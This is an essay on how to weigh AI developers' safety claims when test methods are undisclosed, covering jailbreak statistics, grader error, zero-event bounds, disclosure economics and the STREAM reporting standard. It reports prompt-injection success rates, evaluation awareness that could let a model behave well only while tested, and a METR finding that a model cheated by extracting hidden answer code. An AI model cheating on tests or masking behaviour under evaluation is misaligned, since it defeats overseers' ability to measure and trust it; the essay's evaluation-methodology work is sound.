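# Evidence standards for AI safety claims made without disclosed methods

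## What a safety claim says and what it can leave out

A safety claim is a statement that an AI model or system has a property that bears on harm. Companies that build large AI models publish such claims. A developer may state, for example, that a model refuses to help with weapons or that it lacks some dangerous skill. Regulators, customers and researchers rely on these claims, usually without any means of running the tests themselves. When OpenAI introduced a report on how developers could make their claims checkable, it acknowledged that outsiders find it difficult to verify whether a company's systems reflect its stated principles. The report listed ten remedies, including third-party audits and secure hardware.

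Most safety claims appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks (some companies call it a model card or model report). The form goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, final version 2019), in which Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard record of a model's intended use and measured performance, so that buyers and regulators could compare models. These records were meant to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages.

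A developer might claim that its model "resists 99% of jailbreak attempts". A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The claim amounts to an attack success rate of 1%, where the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under a stated counting rule. To know what the claim means, a reader needs the method, which is everything the developer did to reach the result, from choosing test items to the final analysis.

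### What the 99% leaves open

The sentence does not identify the attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts that its makers had written to breach AI companies' usage policies. One prompt was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one of the ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly permitted. A model that answered the permitted prompts would be marked down for harmless behaviour. A test can also overstate safety, since a developer could reach 99% by testing only against attacks it had already trained the model to withstand. Anthropic cautioned in the Opus 5 card that fixed datasets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Both problems are failures of validity, the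 extent to which a test measures what the claim is about.

The sentence also doesn't identify which version of the model it covers. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. xAI's Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, and the results in the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) are for the single-agent mode unless otherwise noted.

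Then there is the grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success or a failure. Suppose that a share α of attacks truly succeeds. The share that the developer should expect to measure is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the proportion of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR the proportion of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case of two systems that both truly fail half the time, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. Because the grader's mistakes fall differently on the two systems, one scores 60% and the other 46%. For the claim about 99%, a grader that recognised only one harmful answer in ten, and never raised a false alarm, would turn a true success rate of 10% into a reported 1%.

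The number of tries can matter more than any of this. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, ten tries give an attacker about a 10% chance and 392 tries give 98%. (392 is the number of answers per prompt in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined.) So a developer could correctly report that a model resists 99% of attempts, while another team correctly reports that it broke the same model on 98% of its goals, with 392 tries at each.

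Measured attack success rates tend to climb more slowly than the formula implies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, about an older Anthropic model, reports rates of 4.7% for one try, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates for ten and a hundred would be roughly 38% and 99%. The gap is probably because some targets are easy to attack successfully and others are very hard. If so, nobody can calculate a many-try rate from an average per-try rate without results for each target.

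### Scores and judgements, models and systems

"In our test, 99% of attempts failed" is a description. Readers usually take it as a claim about the attempts that real attackers will make, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an inferential claim because it generalises from a sample to a population. "The model is safe enough to release" is an evaluative claim, which also depends on what the remaining 1% could do. The same 1% might be tolerable if it produces rude jokes but not if it produces instructions for a nerve agent.

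In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) offer a working rule for identifying normative claims in papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They treat a claim as normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy implications use it to support a deployment decision or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. A benchmark number reported without such an argument falls outside the rule. This seems workable for research papers, but it fits launch announcements less well because their readers will tend to take a bare score as a judgement even if the developer never states one.

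A claim about a model also differs from a claim about a deployed system, which is the model plus its standing instructions, filters and access rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Fable 5.1 is on general release with safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

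A model can be much easier to attack without its safeguards than with them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. On that test, Anthropic could truthfully have claimed more than 99% resistance for the system with safeguards or less than 70% for the model alone. A business customer mostly needs the system figure, but anyone worried about theft of the weights needs the model figure, because a thief would not have to run the safeguards.

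### Five forms of claim

A rate, such as the 99%, is true if it holds across all the attacks the claim covers. Showing this requires a defined population of attacks, a test set that represents it, and a grader whose errors the developer has measured.

A comparison ("our safest model") is true if both models took the same test under the same counting rule and the grader erred equally on both. Published comparisons don't always meet these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that credited a new jailbreak method with 89% success against 31% for an established one. The study counted the new method as successful if the best of 392 answers was harmful, but allowed the established method only one answer per prompt. Anthropic's comparison of prompt-injection results allowed the same number of tries against each model. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against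 Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its rivals through public services that may have had some, which would if anything understate its lead. But Anthropic also selected the 1,130 attacks, and an outsider cannot tell how much that choice affected the gap. Even a fair comparison only ranks the models, and the safest of them may still be unsafe.

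When a developer claims that a model is below a threshold, the threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will act. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, is the ability to stand in for the scarce human experts a team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The claim is true if the model's full ability falls short of that level. The evidence therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation produces scores that understate what the model can do. Deciding from the scores whether a model has reached the threshold also takes judgement. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests in this field, but Anthropic judged Opus 5 the less capable of the two based on other evidence. Anthropic also concluded that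 Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, but held that judgement "with some uncertainty".

Absence claims, such as "we found no hidden goals", are easy to misread. Anthropic wrote of Fable 5.1 that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Read literally, this is true if a search found nothing, even if such a jailbreak exists. The search is evidence that none exists only to the extent that it would probably have found one. Searches for hidden goals have a further problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave well until the test ends, so the testing itself can cause a search to find nothing.

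A universal claim, such as "it cannot be jailbroken", is true only if no attack would work. No finite number of failed attacks can prove it, because a single success would disprove it. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the two-hundredth. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the coding result that prompt injection cannot work on the model. A universal claim needs a different kind of argument, for instance that the system has no network connection and so cannot send data over one.

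Vishwarupe and colleagues instead sort claims by subject and set out what a checker would need for each type. They wrote the examples themselves as illustrations, and the fourth is nearly the same as the claim used here.

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What developers typically leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench, a public test | Prompts, grading procedure, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to graders, reasons for the threshold |
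| Alignment reduction | Training cuts toxic output by 80% against the base model | Training settings, reward model, test pipeline, base model | Reward model and pipeline |
| Red-team summary | Outside attackers found no help with mass-casualty weapons above a threshold | Protocol, threshold and its rationale, scope of the test set | Protocol and rationale |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, text of the model's written principles, scoring rules, model snapshot | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
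| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, graders' qualifications, scoring criteria | A precise method, access for independent testers |

The last column records their judgement of common practice, and they give no count of system cards to support it.

### Degrees of disclosure

A developer discloses the least when it says that a model is safe, or that it ran tests, without giving a result. It discloses more when it publishes only a result, such as 99%. It can also summarize the method, with details such as the kinds of attack and the number of prompts. Beyond that, it can show the full method to reviewers who have agreed to keep it confidential and give the public a summary, or it can publish the full method.

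These degrees determine how far other people can check the claim. Reproducing a result means obtaining it again with the original team's materials, which catches mistakes in running the test and calculating the result. Replicating it means obtaining a consistent result with one's own materials, which also tests whether the finding depended on one particular set of prompts. Outsiders who have only a summary can attempt a replication, but if they measure 90% where the developer reported 99%, they cannot tell whether the developer erred or their own attacks were harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit the strength of a claim according to who may see its method. STREAM is a standard for what reports of chemical and biological tests should contain.

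xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 is a clear case of assertion alone. The model came out on the night of July 9, by the account of Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*. Eight days later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, an article in Fortune, reported that xAI had published no system card and had not answered questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals", and gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, asked in public which tests these were and whether xAI had done them properly. Hendrycks's statement could not answer him, since it would have been equally true whatever the tests had found.

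xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, six weeks after the release. In it xAI reported that the model had outscored human experts on two biology tests, with 47% against 38.4% on finding errors in laboratory protocols and 60% against 22.1% on virology troubleshooting (the figures are for the version it sells to programmers). The company called expert-level biology its area of highest concern and said that it had deployed filters in response. If these were among the tests Hendrycks meant, the bare assertion in July covered results that readers had good reason to want. The card does not settle what the July product was like, because it describes the versions on offer in August and xAI had changed the model's instructions in the meantime.

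The card's jailbreak figures come close to the 99% claim. xAI wrote thousands of harmful queries in six languages, added jailbreaks to them and had another model grade the replies; Grok 4 answered between 0% and 1%. xAI did not name the grading model, list the attacks or state how many tries each query received. On AgentHarm, a public test of harmful tasks that a model carries out with tools, Grok 4 complied 14% of the time without a jailbreak. Other teams can run AgentHarm but not xAI's private queries, so the level of disclosure varies from one result to the next. xAI concluded from these results and its safeguards that Grok 4 presents "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control".

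The filters are a weak point in that conclusion. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that xAI didn't explain what its "filters" were or how good they were. The first complaint is a little harsh, since the card describes the filters as model-based and names the subjects they block. The second is correct, because xAI gave no figure for how often the filters stop a dangerous request.

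## What a reader can infer from a result without a method

A reader who has only the result cannot assess it as a measurement, because a demanding test and a trivial one can produce the same figure. The result is still a claim by a developer who probably knows more than the reader, so it would be odd to ignore it completely. How much it should change the reader's view depends mainly on how an unsafe model would have done on the same test, and the developer has not reported that.

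### What a pass is worth

Suppose that a developer announces that its model passed a safety test. The reader starts out thinking the model as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a safe model would pass 95% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then gives

P(safe | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × u),

where the left side is the probability that the model is safe given that it passed, and u is the probability that an unsafe model would pass.

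If the test catches 90% of unsafe models, u is 0.10 and belief in safety rises from 50% to about 90%. If the test catches only 20% of them, u is 0.80 and belief rises to about 54%. The announcement is the same in both cases. A reader who thinks the two kinds of test equally likely should use the average u of 0.45, which gives about 68%. This is a little below the midpoint of 90% and 54% because weak tests produce more passes, so the pass is itself a reason to suspect a weak test. (The probability that the developer used the better test falls from 50% to 37.5%.)

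The 68% figure assumes that strong and weak tests are equally common, which nothing in the announcement supports. If a more suspicious reader assumed that every unsafe model would pass, their confidence that the model is safe would fall to 49%, slightly below where it started, because a safe model occasionally fails.

Readers may also disagree about the starting point of 50%. A pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/u, whatever the odds were beforehand. The better test multiplies them by 9.5 and the weaker one by about 1.2. Someone who began at 10% would reach 51% with the better test and 12% with the weaker one. Two readers who disagree about how likely a model is to be safe can therefore still agree on how much a pass raises the odds, but only if they know u.

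A reader needs the method to estimate u. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a low score on a test of dangerous skills may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers did too little to elicit it, or that safeguards lowered the score and nobody tried hard to get past them. A reader cannot tell which explanation is right from the name of a public test. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA, a published biology test, that it had changed from multiple choice to written answers. OpenAI disclosed this change and said that it made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not detect an undisclosed change that made a test easier.

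Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. Suppose the developer runs five independent tests of the better kind and announces a pass if the model passes any of them. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so the developer announces a pass for it 41% of the time. The announcement therefore raises a reader's belief that the model is safe to only about 71%, compared with 90% for a single test that the developer had committed to reporting. With twenty tests, the figure would be 53%. If the developer had instead reported that the model passed all five, belief would exceed 99.9%. Real tests tend to share blind spots, which makes reporting the best of five less misleading than this example suggests, and passing all five weaker evidence. But a reader who hears only that the model "passed" cannot tell whether it passed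 every test or only some.

Developers can report results selectively in several ways. McCaslin and colleagues describe developers publishing results only for versions of a model with safeguards. In tests of general ability, companies have tried several variants of a model on the same benchmark and compared their own models with outdated scores from competitors. McCaslin and colleagues say only that similar problems might arise in safety tests.

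### When nothing went wrong

Developers often report that no attack succeeded or that no tester found a dangerous skill. Surgeons face the same problem when a complication has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n.

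If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this outcome satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Even at n = 20, this approximation gives 15%, compared with the exact figure of 14%.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data could not exclude a rate of 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, the limit for a series of about 25 patients. They thought it premature or even irresponsible to call such an operation "the method of choice" based on one study.

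If the 200 failed prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment were independent, they would put the success rate below about 1.5%. A developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success to support a claim of 99.9% resistance.

A reader who knows only that no attack succeeded can't bound the attack success rate without knowing the number of trials. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is 95% after one trial, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. If the number isn't reported, the reader has to allow for zero trials, because "we have observed no successful attacks" is true even if nobody attempted one.

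A large n can mislead as well. Two hundred rewordings of the same attack may amount to little more than one trial, since whatever stops the first will probably stop the others. The trials also provide no evidence about kinds of attack that the testers left out. When researchers report no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the safety of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly they looked and how many patients they followed for how long. Less thorough checking raises the limit, which becomes 3/(n × d) if a grader recognises only a share d of the successful attacks. For 300 attempts and a grader that recognises one success in ten, the limit is 10% instead of 1%.

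Some statisticians dislike the rule because it gives a worst case that people use as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining the limits for several risks compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian calculation that starts from everything already known about the risk, on the principle that it is "better to be candid than conservative". The objections are reasonable, but the Bayesian calculation also needs n.

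### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls a result "bad evidence, no test" when the data agree with the claim but the method was practically certain to produce agreement and had little chance of finding a flaw. She calls a test severe if the data agree with the claim and the claim would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. In the example above, a test that catches 90% of unsafe models is fairly severe. One that catches 20% is not, because an unsafe model would pass it 80% of the time.

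Severity depends on how the test would have turned out under other conditions, which a result alone doesn't show. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics whom Mayo quotes, wanted "not an isolated record, but a reliable method of procedure", and a figure such as 99% on its own is an isolated record.

One of her illustrations is a scandal in cancer research. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University in which Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins offered to use a tumour's properties to predict which chemotherapy would work. Researchers usually test such a model on samples they did not use to build it. A student later revealed as a whistleblower had complained that the team included only the samples that fitted the model best and removed over half of the original ones. A model tested that way could hardly fail, and a reader who saw only the resulting accuracy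 could not have known how the samples were chosen.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, calls choosing data in this way a biasing selection effect. Her definition covers choices that violate the severity requirement and choices that leave severity "incapable of being assessed". An undisclosed method fits the second description, because the developer may have tested its model severely, but readers have no grounds for saying that it did.

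Many Bayesians deny that severity should affect how one weighs a result. They rely on the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in the data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the experimenter chose the hypothesis in advance or stopped collecting data at a favourable moment. Mayo objects that someone using a method that ignores such things can find strong evidence for a claim even though little has been done to rule out the claim's flaws.

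This dispute matters less for a result without a method, because the likelihood principle applies to someone who has the data, and the reader of an announcement has only what the developer chose to announce. The probability of that announcement depends on how many tests the developer ran. The five-test calculation was Bayesian throughout, and it still lowered the figure for the announced pass from 90% to 71%.

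A claim can be probable even if it has been poorly tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed well before they properly tested for it, around 2012. Similarly, a reader may think a new model is safe because its predecessors caused no harm. That view may be sensible, but the reader held it before the developer announced a result, and the result adds little support if the reader can't assess the test.

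A test can also rule out one possibility and leave many others open. Mayo takes an example from her opponents, in which a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black. The observation favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite factor, but it hardly rules out that only 30% are white. Likewise, if a model refuses ten harmful requests out of ten, we can rule out that it never refuses. But a model that refuses only 90% of such requests would also get a perfect score about a third of the time.

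### What readers can infer from silence

Developers choose whether to publish their methods, and readers can draw conclusions from the choice. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can tell that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak, and so on down to zero. By the same reasoning, "at least six apples" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. In this process, which economists call unravelling, buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has said, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

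A result announced without a method is vague because tests of different strengths could have produced it. If unravelling worked for AI companies, readers would assume the weakest of those tests. Developers with strong tests would then publish their methods to escape that assumption, and only developers with weak tests would withhold theirs.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one but cannot misreport any. Buyers should respond with "extreme skepticism" if communication is free and they can detect when the salesman withholds data. The second condition is demanding because a reader who doesn't know how many tests a developer ran cannot tell whether the developer withheld any results.

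Unravelling also depends on honesty. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that it requires antifraud laws strong enough to stop sellers from lying. Grossman also requires that somebody can cheaply verify what the seller said. His example of a claim too vague to check is a doctor's boast, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". He treats a claim that the seller will not guarantee as the same as saying nothing. "Our model is safe" is similarly vague. "99% of attempts failed" is more exact, but nobody can check it without access to the attempts.

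The argument weakens further if disclosure has a cost, such as helping a firm's competitors. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Robert Verrecchia, 1983) shows that a firm then speaks only if its news is good enough to be worth the cost, so silence may mean bad or middling news. Suppose that labelling a box costs the seller the value of ten apples and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent, and buyers value an unlabelled box at ten apples, the average for that group. A seller with exactly 20 ends up with ten either way. If the cost rises to 30 apples, sellers with up to 60 stay silent and an unlabelled box is worth 30. A reader should therefore hold silence against the seller less when disclosure costs more.

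Buyers may also be unsure whether the seller has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye examined this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If half of all sellers have never counted their apples and cannot prove that they haven't, an unlabelled box is worth about 41. A seller who has counted 30 then gains by leaving the box unlabelled, because buyers can't tell which sellers have counted. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* also finds that unravelling fails when the audience is uncertain what the speaker knows.

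Both exceptions apply to AI developers, but they don't excuse every omission. Publishing the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards creates an information hazard, a risk of harm from true information, so readers shouldn't assume the worst when a developer leaves them out. McCaslin and colleagues accept this reason for withholding details, provided an independent party sees them. But stating the number of attempts or the grader's error rate takes little effort and would rarely help an attacker. When a developer omits details like these, as xAI did in its card for Grok 4, the sceptical inference is much stronger.

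xAI's earlier silence illustrates Dye's exception. Until Dan Hendrycks mentioned the company's tests, readers could not be sure that there were any results to publish. His statement removed much of that doubt, and so gave readers a better reason than before to suspect that the results were unwelcome. The biology scores in the August card are consistent with that suspicion, although xAI may simply have needed the time to write the card.

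### Taking an expert's word

People believe many things because experts say so, without having seen the evidence. John Hardwig defended this practice in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, who had to rely on one another because no one person could have done all the work. He concluded that having good reason to think someone else has good reasons for a claim can be a good reason to believe it. A reader could therefore rationally believe a safety claim without learning the method.

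The reader still needs reason to believe that the developer is competent, did the work carefully and reports it honestly. The physicists had some reason to believe this, because other laboratories in their field could attempt the same measurement and would gain by exposing a mistake. A developer that withholds its method makes such exposure less likely, and it also profits if readers believe the claim.

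In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. When a developer does not disclose its method, readers lose most of the first kind. The developer also has an obvious interest in the result, though that does not make the result false.

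Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears if they did not judge independently. Goldman argues that a follower who would repeat a guru's opinion whether or not it was true adds no evidence for it. In Bayesian terms, the follower's agreement is equally probable either way, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A press report or customer briefing that repeats a developer's 99% figure likewise adds no evidence. A second expert who has seen the confidential record can add evidence, because that expert might have disagreed.

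### Grounds for partial credit

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that when reviewers cannot see the evidence for a claim, even in confidence, a paper may mention the claim as context but may not use it to conclude that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. A conference has good reason to be this strict, since authors would have little incentive to show their methods if they could get full credit without doing so. But a reader who only wants an accurate belief does not need to maintain that incentive, and some undisclosed results deserve some weight.

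Admissions against interest are the easiest claims to believe. Developers seldom have a motive to invent failures, and the method matters much less for a failure than for a pass. Suppose the developer in the first example reports a failure. Since a safe model fails only 5% of the time, the probability that the model is safe drops from 50% to about 5% if the test catches 90% of unsafe models, and to 20% if it catches 20%. A reader who doesn't know which test the developer used arrives at about 8%. This reasoning depends on the 5% rate, which would be much higher for a test full of harmless prompts.

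Some admissions harm a developer less than they appear to. When xAI published Grok 4's virology score, it both disclosed a hazard and advertised an ability. Candour about one result also does not establish the favourable results published beside it, since a developer could concede a minor fault to make the rest more believable.

A developer with a good track record has a reputation to protect. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) builds on a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high for the sake of future profits. This incentive works only if buyers eventually discover the quality. Outsiders can start testing a claim about jailbreaks as soon as a model goes on sale, but they may never learn whether a claim about hidden goals was true. Track records are also short. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, even if ten past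 claims all held up, the developer's rate of false claims could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. That limit also assumes that the new claim resembles the old ones.

Penalties for false statements help keep developers truthful, which unravelling requires, but they have not always been enough in other industries. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. A penalty also requires a statement that someone can prove false. The developer that ran five tests and announced one pass has said nothing literally untrue, although the law may also punish misleading omissions. A reader can therefore trust "we made 3,000 attempts and none succeeded" more than "the risk is low", because one internal record could prove the first statement false.

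Grossman suggests a warranty for cases where nobody can easily verify quality. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who promises to pay for breakdowns stands to lose money if the car is badly built. He assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of what is sold, but harm from an AI model also depends on its users. A warranty might still work for minor harms, but a promise to pay for a catastrophe means little if the damage would exceed the company's assets.

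Replication by outsiders supplies its own evidence, so it does not rely on the developer's honesty. Suppose another team publishes its method, its test catches 90% of unsafe models, and the model passes. This result alone would raise a reader's confidence in the model's safety from 50% to 90%. If the developer's own test, with its method undisclosed, had already raised that confidence to 68%, and the two tests err independently, the second pass would raise it to 95%. Most of the reader's confidence would come from the test with the published method.

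A failed replication is harder to interpret. When Baggerly and Coombes, researchers at another cancer centre, tried the Duke prediction model and kept the training and test samples separate, its predictions were no better than chance. By Mayo's account, Potti dismissed their finding, saying they had not used his method. Medical journals were reluctant to publish the criticism, and the trials stopped only after it emerged that Potti had exaggerated the honours on his CV. Baggerly and Coombes at least knew enough about the method to say what they had done differently and why it mattered. A developer that has disclosed nothing can always reply that its critics ran a different test, and the critics cannot show that the difference is unimportant.

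## The record that should accompany a test result

If a developer wants outsiders to check its results in detail, as Baggerly and Coombes did with the Duke team's, it has to publish a record of the test along with the score. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues released in August 2025, specifies what such a record should contain. It covers question-and-answer tests of whether a model has abilities that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

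STREAM has 28 criteria in six parts. Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a full version, worth one point. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for answers marked by people and those for answers marked by a model, so a test usually has to meet 19 to 23 of them. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any applicable criterion.

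McCaslin and colleagues built their standard from a checklist that one of them had written for reading reports of test results. The three lead authors each extended it, merged their drafts and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two published reports, and the team reworded criteria in response. The comment round gave people at AI companies a chance to object to anything burdensome or hazardous, which makes it harder for a developer to call the standard impractical. The team also wrote sample answers and found that many criteria take only a few sentences to meet.

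### What the test was for

In the part on threat relevance, the developer must state which ability the test measures and which threat it bears on, including who might misuse the model and how. One sample answer describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A developer that leaves this out can offer a low score as reassurance about a threat the test has little to do with.

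The developer must also state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In another sample answer, a score below 60%, the level of science students, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. This is because the questions are easier than the real work. A score above 60% only means that more testing is needed. A developer that never states a cut-off can see a score of 65% and then decide that it is acceptable.

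Finally, the developer must print at least one question with an answer, redacted if necessary, and state whether it is typical. A sample can quickly expose a bad test. For example, the 160 "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on dating apps. That makes it less alarming that models complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts even without a jailbreak, and with as many as 94% in certain categories.

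Developers have good reason to publish a sample of a test and keep the rest private. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with a US government centre. Scale AI's head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models learn widely distributed tests, so a trustworthy test must use questions that no model has seen.

### How the test was built and scored

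STREAM's longest part covers how the test was built and scored. The developer should give the number of questions and, if it used only some of a longer test, explain how it picked them. It should also describe the form of the answers and say who wrote the marking scheme and who checked it. If people marked the answers, readers need to know the markers' qualifications, whether the markers knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If a model did the marking, readers need its name, its instructions and the results of any comparison with human markers.

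Omissions from this record can hide errors in either direction. A marking scheme that rejects correct answers in unexpected units makes a capable model look ignorant, and therefore safe if the test is of dangerous knowledge. Other errors make a safe model look dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful reply. In another study, the grader counted replies containing only an end-of-text marker as harmful until the researchers filtered them out.

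The rule for counting successes can matter even more than the grader. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

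METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

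METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Stealing the answer doesn't show whether a model can do the task, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability and counting it as success may overstate it. Someone who read only "11.3 hours" would not know about this problem. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is a reason to record that wording too.

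### Results with and without safeguards

STREAM's section on elicitation requires the developer to identify the exact model version it tested and say whether the public received the same one. The developer must also list the active safeguards, describe any attempts to get around them, and report the prompts, tools and time limits. Without these details, a low score may only reflect refusals or weak elicitation. STREAM cites research in which a single technique, such as letting the model use tools, raised a model's score to that of a much larger model.

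*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. The model tested without safeguards should refuse nothing, so that its score approximates what an attacker could obtain by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. The score with safeguards is not an upper limit on the harm, because someone may later find a better attack.

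The two results can combine in four ways. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to release, perhaps even with its weights. If it lacks the abilities but complies, it may be harmless for now, but the developer has learned that its safeguards might not work on a more capable successor. A capable model that refuses may be safe as an online service if the developer protects the weights and restricts customers' ability to retrain it. A capable model that complies needs stronger safeguards before any release. If a developer publishes only one of the two results, readers can't tell which of two quite different situations applies.

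Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024 and summarise the results in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used a public set of chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other models complied with fewer than 15%.

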